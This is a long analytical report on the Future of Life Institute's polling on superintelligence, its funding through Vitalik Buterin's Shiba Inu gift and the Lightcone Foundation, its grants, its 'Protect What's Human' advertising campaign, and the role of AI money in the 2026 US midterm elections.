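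The most important omission for FLI's campaign is a question about tool AI. Aguirre said in the press release that many people want powerful AI tools. He is very likely right, since 83% of respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop even expert-level AI. But Bryson Gillette defined expert-level AI as autonomous, which is close to what Aguirre wants to stop. Nobody asked respondents whether they would accept slower cures in return for limiting AI to tools, though such a question might well have helped FLI.

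### The poll behind the Declaration

FLI's second poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters through online panels on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The write-up, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), does not name a polling firm. According to the write-up, the survey included questions about fictional politicians and policies as attention checks, and answers from people who failed them counted for less.

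The full results are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). One question asked how far people agreed that building superintelligence should be "prohibited" until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Of the respondents, 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 24% were not sure, 7% disagreed somewhat and 2% disagreed strongly. This is the most direct evidence of public support for the ban, because the question uses the word "prohibited". But the published questionnaire does not define superintelligence, which may be why so many people were unsure.

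Respondents could agree with one principle without giving up another, so FLI also showed people two principles at a time and asked which they supported more. People chose the ban on superintelligence in 43% of its pairings, compared with 50% for a typical principle, and it ranked 26th out of 33.

| Principle | Agree | Share of contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must remain in control of AI | 83% | 70% |
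| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 77% | 69% |
| No AI that can copy or improve itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 61% |
| AI should empower users and not make them dependent | 71% | 51% |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 69% | 43% |
| AI development should prioritise solving real problems | 71% | 40% |
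| Society should share the benefits of AI broadly | 67% | 33% |

The ranking does little to support the case for tool AI. The principle about solving real problems, one of the closest to tool AI, did slightly worse than the ban. The principle about empowering users did better but was only average.

The third row would be weak support for FLI's later call to halt recursive self-improvement, because the question combined self-improvement with resisting shutdown and controlling weapons of mass destruction. Someone who objected only to giving AI control of nuclear weapons would still have agreed.

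The agreement figures are also less exact than they look. FLI asked respondents twice, in identical words, whether they agreed that AI companies must be honest about what their systems can and cannot do. The first time, 83% agreed and 3% disagreed. When the principle appeared again 26 questions later, 76% agreed and 11% disagreed. Strong disagreement was 6% to 10% for every principle in the last three sections, including those protecting children, compared with 1% to 4% in the first section. Respondents were probably tired or annoyed by then. The question on superintelligence came early, so its 69% may be slightly inflated relative to the figures for later principles.

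The poll's most quoted result is that 80% of voters prefer the pro-human vision and 10% prefer fast development. Among Trump voters, the split was 73% to 14%. Respondents chose between two paragraphs, one supporting human control, privacy, the protection of children and liability for harm, and the other supporting fast development of powerful AI with low barriers and narrow liability. Anyone who wanted modest rules had to pick the first, and neither paragraph mentioned China or new medical treatments. The result is good evidence that very few voters want almost no rules, but it reveals little about how strict voters want the rules to be.

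### Trump voters and the advertising states

The survey of Trump voters that FLI publicised in January 2026 came from another organisation, the Institute for Family Studies, which endorsed the Declaration two months later (Future of Life Institute, *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*, 2026). *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that the survey covered almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah.

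Toscano and Stone ran an experiment in which each respondent considered one hypothetical candidate for Congress, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Trump voters were more likely to support a Republican who wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children. In strongly Republican states, they were less likely to support one who wanted to stop the states from regulating AI, though Republicans nationally were fairly neutral on that position. The random assignment makes this better evidence than a simple opinion question, but Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's reports of how they would change their vote too literally. None of the positions they tested was about superintelligence.

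They also asked people whether they agreed with quotations, without naming the speakers. 38% agreed and 18% disagreed with a statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would speed up scientific progress. Opinion was more evenly divided on the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are more open to limited, scientific uses of AI than to AI as a cause in itself. These questions come closer to testing tool AI's appeal than anything in FLI's own polls.

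FLI provides less evidence about the five states where it began advertising in February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, claims that large majorities in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina strongly support regulating AI, but gives no figures and names no poll. Other polls make the claim plausible. Toscano and Stone found that support for regulation in Kentucky and Michigan was about as high as nationally, or higher. In Iowa, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2026) found that 79% favoured a treaty against AI weapons that fire without a human command, the same as nationally. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. But that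 institute also campaigns for regulation, and people who worry about AI's risks or favour a weapons treaty don't necessarily support the laws FLI was advertising.

Just before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Bryson Gillette appears to have run this study too, but that alone does not make it an FLI poll. The questions are too different for "over half" and the 64% of a year earlier to show a trend.

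### Independent polls

FLI does not seem to have inflated the public's general wariness of AI, since pollsters with no stake in its campaign get similar answers to similar questions. In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted to keep it under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). When FLI asked people to choose between two statements, 77% chose human control. Support for independent safety standards was lower in FLI's February poll, at 72%, than in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found 86% support that September.

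The results on superintelligence are harder to check because independent pollsters usually ask about AI as a whole. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances. This is compatible with FLI's position, which would let most AI development continue. It fits less well with the 64% who supported an immediate pause in Bryson Gillette's poll, though the proposed pause applied only to advanced AI and would end once the technology was proven safe.

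Answers to questions about extinction vary widely between polls. A YouGov poll from March 2025, which the Future of Life Institute cites, found that 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. Eighteen months later, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. AI improved a great deal in between, so some of the increase is probably real. But a "potential threat" is also much easier to be concerned about than the end of the human race. Fox News includes a standard warning with its polls that the wording and order of questions can influence results.

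### From caution to a law

Two polls that mentioned China found broader support for caution on AI than for strict regulation. Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March whether the bigger risk was light regulation or strict government regulation that might let China take the lead. Light regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation was for 33%, and 23% were unsure. The samples and answer options differed, so not all of the gap between the polls is due to wording.

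People also disagree about who should be in charge of AI. In FLI's 2025 poll, respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%. The Associated Press found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI.

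AI is not necessarily what voters care about most. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 38% of parents worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, compared with 51% for health, 50% for crime, 47% for the quality of education and 21% for climate change. Nearly half of voters were not worried at all about losing their own job to AI within two years. Politicians can probably regulate AI without much public opposition, at least if the rules protect children or hold companies liable. A ban on superintelligence is riskier for them, because nobody has yet shown that most voters would still support it after a campaign warning about China and delayed cures.

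## Where does the money come from?

Nearly all of FLI's money comes from a single gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021. FLI later moved a large part of the proceeds to a second charity, the Lightcone Foundation, which now covers almost all of FLI's costs. In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from the political campaign that his gift pays for.

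### The early donors

Elon Musk was FLI's first large donor. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million for research grants, and FLI's *Finances* page credits him with seeding the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, one of the five founders, also gave money while serving on the board. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, contributed $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum. Its own grants list includes general support of between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. FLI now denies any affiliation with effective altruism.

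FLI raised only $13.5 million in its first seven years, according to the tax filings on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. In 2020 it raised $482,000 and paid no salaries.

### A gift of Shiba Inu

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that began more or less as a joke and whose price depends mostly on attention. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* describes a post in which Buterin explained that the coin's creators sent him half of the supply to promote it. In 2021 he gave coins to FLI and to CryptoRelief, which was raising money for COVID relief in India.

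FLI's share was nominally worth $665.8 million, about 50 times everything it had raised before. Buterin says FLI got roughly $500 million for it, more than he had expected, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*.

Both figures can be right. A charity records a donated asset at its market value on the day it arrives. But a coin's market price is only the price of the latest trades, which are usually small. Selling a large part of the supply pushes the price down, so each batch sells for less than the one before. A meme coin's price can also collapse for other reasons while the owner is still selling.

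ProPublica's figures give a rough idea of how much FLI lost this way. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on assets it sold in 2021, which would bring the gift down to about $542 million. It lost another $90.0 million on sales in 2022. If all of that was also on Shiba Inu, the gift brought in about $452 million. But FLI had probably put some of the proceeds into other investments by then, and 2022 was a bad year for shares, so the true figure is likely in between, which is consistent with Buterin's figure of $500 million.

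### Where it went in 2022

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started 2022 with $537.1 million and finished it with $11.6 million. Its *Statements of Financial Position*, which it filed with the German parliament's register of lobbyists, show that it gave out $372.7 million in grants, lost $150.8 million on investments and spent $6.3 million on running costs.

The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) mentions none of this. It puts total spending on "FLI activities" at $4.4 million and describes five grants, the largest of them $1.1 million. Those five total $3.7 million, or 1% of what FLI gave away that year. The report does call them a selection, but it oddly leaves out a grant of $162.6 million.

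That grant set up the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora, a website for grant seekers, wrongly dates it to 2025. Lightcone's tax filing for 2022, republished on the website Siviq, records the same sum, to the dollar, as income from related organisations. Kindora also gives 2025 as the year of a $25.0 million grant to the Future of Life Foundation, but Cause IQ, a charity database, dates that grant to 2022.

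The other grants on Kindora's list can be dated using Grantable, a similar site that gives the number and total value of FLI's grants for each year. Only one combination fits the totals, and it puts these five grants in 2022:

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162.6 million | To establish a related organisation |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25.0 million | To establish and fund a related organisation |
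| Improve the News Foundation | $3.0 million | To improve the "informational ecosystem" |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1.1 million | To launch Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $0.2 million | Fellowships for machine-learning researchers |

These add up to $191.8 million. The Future of Life Institute's annual report names four other recipients for that year, including the University of Cambridge and the Foresight Institute, but their grants came to only $2.6 million. That still leaves about $180 million without a named recipient. The money may have gone abroad, though this is a guess. Grantable's total for 2024 matches FLI's domestic grants exactly and leaves out another $1.0 million that went to other countries, so a large foreign grant in 2022 would be missing from these lists too.

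Most of the 2022 money that can be traced went to organisations close to FLI's directors. Max Tegmark founded Improve the News, which received $8.3 million from FLI between 2021 and 2023. Anthony Aguirre now sits on the board of Wise Ancestors. The 2023 grants followed the same pattern, with another transfer to Lightcone making up $6.5 million of the $9.2 million total.

### The Lightcone Foundation

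Lightcone is essentially a pool of money overseen by a board. It had no employees in 2022, according to the filing on Siviq, and ended that year with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and private companies. Its one grant was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for a donor-advised fund, an account from which the community foundation makes donations on Lightcone's advice. Such funds are legal and common, but they make money harder to trace because the public filings list the community foundation as the donor.

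Lightcone's board in 2022 consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark. All four were also on FLI's board, whose fifth member was Viktoriya Krakovna. At least three of the four also governed the Future of Life Foundation, according to its filing on Siviq.

On paper, the Future of Life Foundation is at the centre of the group. FLI and Lightcone are both registered as "supporting organisations" whose purpose is to further the Foundation's mission. This status matters for a charity that relies on one gift, because American charities normally have to show broad public support or accept the rules for private foundations, which effectively rule out lobbying. A supporting organisation avoids those rules through its tie to another charity.

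Because the capital is in a separate charity, it would be harder to reach if somebody sued FLI, and the directors can use it for other projects. The arrangement also makes FLI look much poorer than it is. At the end of 2025 FLI had net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks of spending.

### The accounts for 2025

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than two and a half times as much as the year before. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for the two previous years:

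| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.1 | 21.3 | 45.4 |
| Total spending | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| Grants | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Travel and events | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Grants made up two-thirds of the increase in 2025. Spending on marketing and communications tripled, even before FLI announced its $8 million advertising plan in 2026. Payroll grew much more slowly.

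Lightcone gave FLI $45,197,838 in 2025. All other donors together gave $36,821. FLI's *Finances* page mentions "more than 1,800 donations of various sizes" since its founding, which is presumably true but gives a misleading impression of who pays for its work. According to the same page, "our funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending. The audited accounts show hardly any gap because they count the money from Lightcone as income, so the "endowment" must be largely Lightcone's money.

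FLI also shares costs with related organizations. At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation owed it $959,308 and the Beneficial AI Foundation owed it $163,034 for salaries and other bills that FLI had paid for them. A third organization, Future of Life Action and Research, owed $2,883. The auditors list it as a nonprofit with Aguirre on its board but do not say what it does. The small debt suggests that it had barely started work.

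The name may be a clue, because American charities often create a sister group with "Action" in its name to do more lobbying than tax law allows the charity itself. According to its filing on Siviq, FLI could spend up to $1 million on lobbying in 2024 without paying tax on it. It spent $401,201, up from $89,004 in 2021, but a campaign for federal legislation could quickly use up the rest of that allowance.

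### Who receives the grants

The 2025 accounts do not name the recipients of that year's $26.7 million. The tax filing for 2024 does name them, and it is the best available guide to what FLI funds. These were the largest American grants:

- **Silicon Valley Community Foundation**, $2.5 million, to pass on to the youth group Encode, The Elders, the journalism charity Tarbell, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war.
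- **International Association for Safe and Ethical AI**, $1.5 million for general support.
- **Federation of American Scientists**, $750,000 to study how AI affects global risks.
- **CAF America**, $619,861 for more research on nuclear war.
- **Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative**, $365,000 for its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded.
- **Foresight Institute**, $247,000 for a course and toolbox on imagining future worlds.

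Several of these organisations have appeared as FLI's allies. Encode, then called Encode Justice, co-wrote the October 2023 letter, and The Elders co-wrote the letter on long-term threats. Tarbell publishes Transformer, one of the news sites that reported on the Statement on Superintelligence. The Foresight Institute, which published the scenario of a world with tool AI in 2025, received $1 million from FLI in 2022, so the scenario is a less independent endorsement than it looks. These grants don't prove that FLI bought anyone's opinion, since funders naturally choose people who already agree with them. Russell, for example, was warning about AI long before 2024. But the number of organisations on FLI's side is weaker evidence of independent support because FLI funds some of them.

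FLI's largest payment to a contractor in 2024, $1.5 million, went to Mithril Security, a French company, for research on securing computing hardware, which Aguirre's proposed controls on chips would need. The second largest, $1.1 million, went to Bryson Gillette for "communications services". In 2025 Bryson Gillette also ran the poll that FLI released with the Statement. Its publicity work for FLI gave it a commercial reason to keep FLI happy.

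### Buterin's objection

According to CryptoPotato, Buterin wrote in a March 2026 post that his donation does not mean he agrees with FLI's current political stance. He did not ask for the money back. His main complaint, as Particle.news summarises it, is that FLI's plan centred on research when he donated, and it has since turned to cultural and political advocacy.

He also thinks this sort of advocacy is dangerous because a large, well-funded political campaign can have unintended effects. It could produce fragile or authoritarian rules, or a worldwide backlash if governments and companies fight over who controls the technology. One of his examples is pressure to ban open-source AI.

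The accounts partly support his claim that FLI's purpose changed. FLI spent six times as much on marketing and communications in 2025 as in 2023. But it was never purely a research funder. In its 2022 report, it boasted of its "instrumental role" in getting general-purpose systems into the European Union's AI Act, an effort it dates to August 2021. Grants were still by far its largest expense in 2025, although some of them pay for advocacy by others.

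His worry about open-source AI is well founded. Hardly anyone could legally release a powerful open model under the tiers in Aguirre's 2025 essay, and FLI's September 2026 demands would have a similar effect.

The point about authoritarian outcomes is harder to judge. FLI shares the concern, and the Pro-Human Declaration has a heading on concentrated power. But a system that tracks advanced chips around the world and can switch them off remotely would give whoever ran it a great deal of power. FLI would reply that the companies building superintelligence are already gathering more power than that, with less oversight. Buterin prefers to fund defensive technologies, which don't require anyone to control such a system but also wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence.

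FLI's *Finances* page calls Buterin's gift unconditional and says that he "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". FLI kept expanding the campaign after Buterin, its largest donor, called it dangerous. Few charities would do that, so it is good evidence that his views do not affect FLI's work.

### How independent is FLI?

FLI has a strong claim to independence from the AI industry. It refuses money from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, and the current *Finances* page lists Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. It also takes no government money. Nothing in its accounts contradicts these policies. It would be difficult for FLI to campaign against the business plans of the world's richest companies while relying on their donations.

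FLI may be funded partly by the profits of the companies it campaigns against. Lightcone's filing does not list the securities it owns, but an ordinary American index fund includes Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If he still has a stake, a ban on superintelligence would probably cost him money, which is no reason to suspect him of promoting the ban for profit but could lead him to prefer a milder one.

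An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page named Tallinn as the one exception to FLI's rule that donors do not influence its positions. His role has not changed, but the current version describes him as one of five directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules.

FLI is less independent of its own directors. In its 2024 tax filing, it counted only two of the five as independent, presumably Tallinn and Krakovna. Aguirre earned $474,839 from FLI that year, Tegmark earned $457,840 from a related organisation, and Chita-Tegmark is married to Tegmark. In 2025 FLI paid one director $470,826 in salary and another $333,185 in consulting fees, but its accounts don't name either.

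The conflict-of-interest policy relies on the same small group. Directors and officers disclose their interests every year and the whole board reviews the disclosures, according to the filing on Siviq. A subcommittee of independent directors sets salaries by comparing them with those at similar charities. The board found no conflicts in 2024. FLI did report transactions involving conflicts of interest in 2022, when it sent $187.6 million to two organisations that its own directors ran, according to ProPublica. ProPublica's summary does not specify the transactions, which could have been as routine as paying a director's spouse.

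None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. Related charities often share directors, and auditors approved the 2025 accounts without reservations. But most charities have to persuade outside funders every year that their work is worth paying for, whereas FLI's directors have mainly made that decision themselves. If they are wrong about superintelligence, or if the advertising does not work, no donor can end their funding. Buterin can only complain in public, which he has already done.

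FLI will have this freedom only as long as the money lasts. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022 and received $6.5 million more in 2023. If Lightcone was also the source of the investments FLI received in 2023 and 2024, it had given FLI about $70 million by the end of 2025. That would leave roughly $84 million before any investment gains or other grants, enough for less than two years of support at the 2025 rate. Lightcone probably had more, because share prices rose a good deal over those years. Even so, if FLI keeps spending at this pace, it may have to start raising money from others before the end of the decade.

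## What has the institute spent on advertising, and what came of it?

FLI ran its first public advertising campaign, "Before it Controls Us", in 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted that November. FLI says the campaign was meant to make the public aware of superintelligence and what it could do. It can't have been large, because FLI spent only $1.0 million on all its marketing and communications that year.

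The next year, FLI bought a full-page advertisement urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to "Sign SB1047 today" (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans. Newsom vetoed it that September.

### Protect What's Human

FLI's first large-scale advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", began on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI budgeted up to $8 million, starting with six to seven figures in each state. Hardin noted in the launch announcement that several of the five states were considering AI laws. All five also had a Senate election that November.

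The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", ran on television, streaming services and websites, according to *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to ‘protect what’s human’*, a report by the North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine. They show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, parents talking to their children, and children reading and riding bikes.

Combs quotes from two 60-second scripts in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that "the most important intelligence is human". In the other, the narrator asks whether children will still have the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The closing words are "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia, the bereaved mother who later spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, was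 prominent in the campaign.

FLI's advertising hardly mentions superintelligence. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from April 2026. The advertising's two themes match the public's worries about jobs and relationships.

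The advertisements make the case for tool AI in two sentences. The narrator says that people have always had tools, but "they never replaced the people who held them". This claim, which accompanies pictures of farmers, is doubtful because tractors and harvesters are a large part of why so few Americans still farm. It is true only in the narrow sense that the labourers who lost their jobs were not the people driving the tractors.

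Aguirre was more specific when he spoke to Cardinal & Pine. He wanted outside testing of AI systems before release, as with new drugs, and called this the "bare minimum". He also thought people had "a year or two" to get a handle on the technology. The advertisements mentioned neither point. "Regulate AI" is easy to agree with, but a legislator could satisfy it by requiring a label on chatbots.

### How much of the $8 million FLI spent

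At the launch, Hardin wrote that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million". By 4 March, the Future of Life Institute (2026) was writing that it "will spend up to" that amount. Reporters had already given this maximum as the size of the campaign.

The only sum known for a single state is $1.2 million for North Carolina, or about 11 cents per resident. If FLI spent at the same rate per person in the other four states, the first round cost about $3.3 million, more than half of the $5.8 million it spent on all its marketing in 2025. If it spent the same amount in every state, the total was $6 million. FLI does not appear to have published a total since then, or to have announced further rounds or other states, and its 2026 accounts will not come out until 2027.

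### Paid creators

FLI also pays people who already have an audience online. It launched a "digital media accelerator" in 2025 and had funded 30 projects about AI safety by April 2026, its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the Post. The application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is as much as the North Carolina advertising cost.

Other groups pay for similar work that is easily mistaken for FLI's. ControlAI, a separate nonprofit based in Britain, paid for a YouTube collaboration that got 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that got 1.8 million. Hiring creators reached far more people than ControlAI's own channel, whose videos in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total.

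There are no comparable figures for FLI's 30 projects, and a large audience would be weak evidence of persuasion anyway. Even after taking ControlAI's sponsorship, Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us.

Online audiences also reward a more frightening message than the one FLI put on television. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told creators at an event in Berkeley that his video on an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views.

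### What a charity may do in an election

FLI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It can't endorse a candidate, donate to a campaign, or give money to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. A charity that breaks this rule can lose its tax exemption. FLI may still advertise about issues in an election year and lobby for bills up to a limit.

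The lobbying limit may be one reason the advertisements are so vague. The law lets a charity use only a quarter of its tax-free lobbying allowance ($1 million for FLI in 2024) to urge the general public to press for a bill. An advertisement generally counts towards that quarter if it refers to specific legislation and asks people to contact their lawmakers. "Regulate AI" doesn't mention a specific bill, so FLI could probably spend millions on it without reaching the limit.

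Both sides of the fight over AI in the 2026 midterms used organisations with more freedom. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes the two main networks:

- Leading the Future, a super PAC, opposes rules that it thinks would constrain innovation. Its money comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It passes most of what it spends to two other super PACs, one for each party.
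- Public First Action wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic. It is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, so it may take some part in elections and does not have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs.

The industry's nearest equivalent to Protect What's Human is Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future that runs advertisements about legislation. In October 2025 the group was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rules instead of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

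### Small sums in an expensive election

Leading the Future and its affiliates told Axios they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026 (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Neither side spent everything it raised on elections, and Anthropic stipulated that its donations not be used for elections.

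The spending figures below come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

| Who spent it | On what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Issue advertising in five states | At most $8 million |
| Leading the Future | Opposing Alex Bores in one House primary | More than $8.1 million |
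| Public First | Supporting Bores in the same primary | About $15 million |
| AI safety groups and individual donors | Races in both parties, to mid-October | $48 million |
| All AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Crypto super PACs | The midterms as a whole | $170 million |

Some of these sums overlap because Public First's super PACs are also AI super PACs. To defeat Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, Leading the Future spent as much in one congressional district as FLI was prepared to spend in five states. That was more than $10 per resident of the district, compared with 11 cents per resident in North Carolina.

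FLI's advertisements were at least about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the super PACs' advertisements often do not mention it. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements could help elect friendly politicians, but they would not change anybody's mind about regulation.

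The industry also pulled back as the election approached. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but, by late October, had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that threaten their jobs. Claypool is not a neutral source, since Public Citizen endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, but even he did not credit advertising by FLI or anyone else.

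### "The pro-human movement is winning"

Two days after the election, FLI declared a victory. In *The pro-human movement is winning*, Kleinman (2026) wrote that voters in "both ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who "took money from Silicon Valley". He was commenting on the Senate results but did not name a race or mention FLI's advertisements.

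South Carolina fits his description best. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a conservative state. By Stan's count, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham, more than they spent on any other competitive race in the general election. Kansas fits too, though less money was involved. Democrat Adam Hamilton unseated Senator Roger Marshall after an outside group ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned against letting left-wing politicians regulate it.

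Bores lost his primary in June despite Public First's $15 million, although the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Democrat Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent. Rutinel's victory was a win for regulation that Silicon Valley helped bring about, since Anthropic is Public First's best-known backer.

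"Took money" is also imprecise. A super PAC can't give money to a candidate, so Graham did not receive the $4.8 million and could not have refused it.

Kleinman's claim that the technology industry's spending did badly is better supported. Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. They spent $74.7 million on those nine races and $28.3 million on the three their side won. But more than $64 million of the $74.7 million came from the crypto industry, which spent it on the Ohio Senate race to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. His victory was a humiliation for the crypto industry, but it is much weaker evidence of how the AI industry's spending fared.

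### What else explains the results

Party explains much of the election results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. If voters had mainly been choosing between positions on AI, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either group lost. One was Rhett Marques in Alabama, who received $960,000 of support from Public First in his primary and ran in a district redrawn to favour his party.

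The same applies to Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that supports AI regulation. It spent $2.5 million on advertisements against Republican senators in Ohio and Kansas, according to Gold (2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Its preferred candidates won all six races it entered, but a group that backed Democrats for any other reason might well have had a similar record that year.

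AI was a factor for many voters, but not the main one. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) calls the election a turning point for AI policy but adds that people did not vote on AI alone. It suggests that AI fed into worries about the economy and about a government that serves the wealthy. Both newsletters come from organisations that want AI regulated or take FLI's money, which makes their caution more convincing.

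Voters gave their clearest verdict on anything related to AI when they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). People can oppose a data centre over local concerns about electricity, land and noise without caring whether the models inside it are tools or agents. FLI built its advertisements around work and family, so it can't take much credit for this result. A vote against a data centre is also not a vote to ban superintelligence, though fewer data centres would presumably slow its development.

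### Did the advertisements change anything?

FLI advertised in three states where Democrats then won competitive Senate races. Josh Turek beat Ashley Hinson in Iowa, Abdul El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers in Michigan, and Troy Jackson ousted Susan Collins in Maine, where she had held her seat for decades. A conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future had spent money on the loser in all three races, from $171,000 in Iowa to just over $1 million in Michigan.

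Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, where FLI had not announced any advertising. Most of these states are harder for Democrats to win than Michigan or Maine. A national swing would produce the same pattern even without FLI's advertising.

FLI's effect would be hard to isolate even within one state, such as North Carolina. In the state's 1st District, Democrat Don Davis held his seat against Laurie Buckhout. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help her win the primary, and Guardrails Alliance, a group of technology workers and activists who want stronger regulation, then spent $612,000 against her. Guardrails Alliance's spending against this one named candidate, in one of 14 districts, was equal to half of FLI's budget for the whole state.

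The campaign's timing makes a large effect on votes even less likely. Political advertising usually shifts opinion only slightly, and the effect tends to fade within weeks. FLI's campaign began nine months before the election, and there is no sign that it bought a second round of ads in the autumn. FLI also could not tell viewers which candidate to choose.

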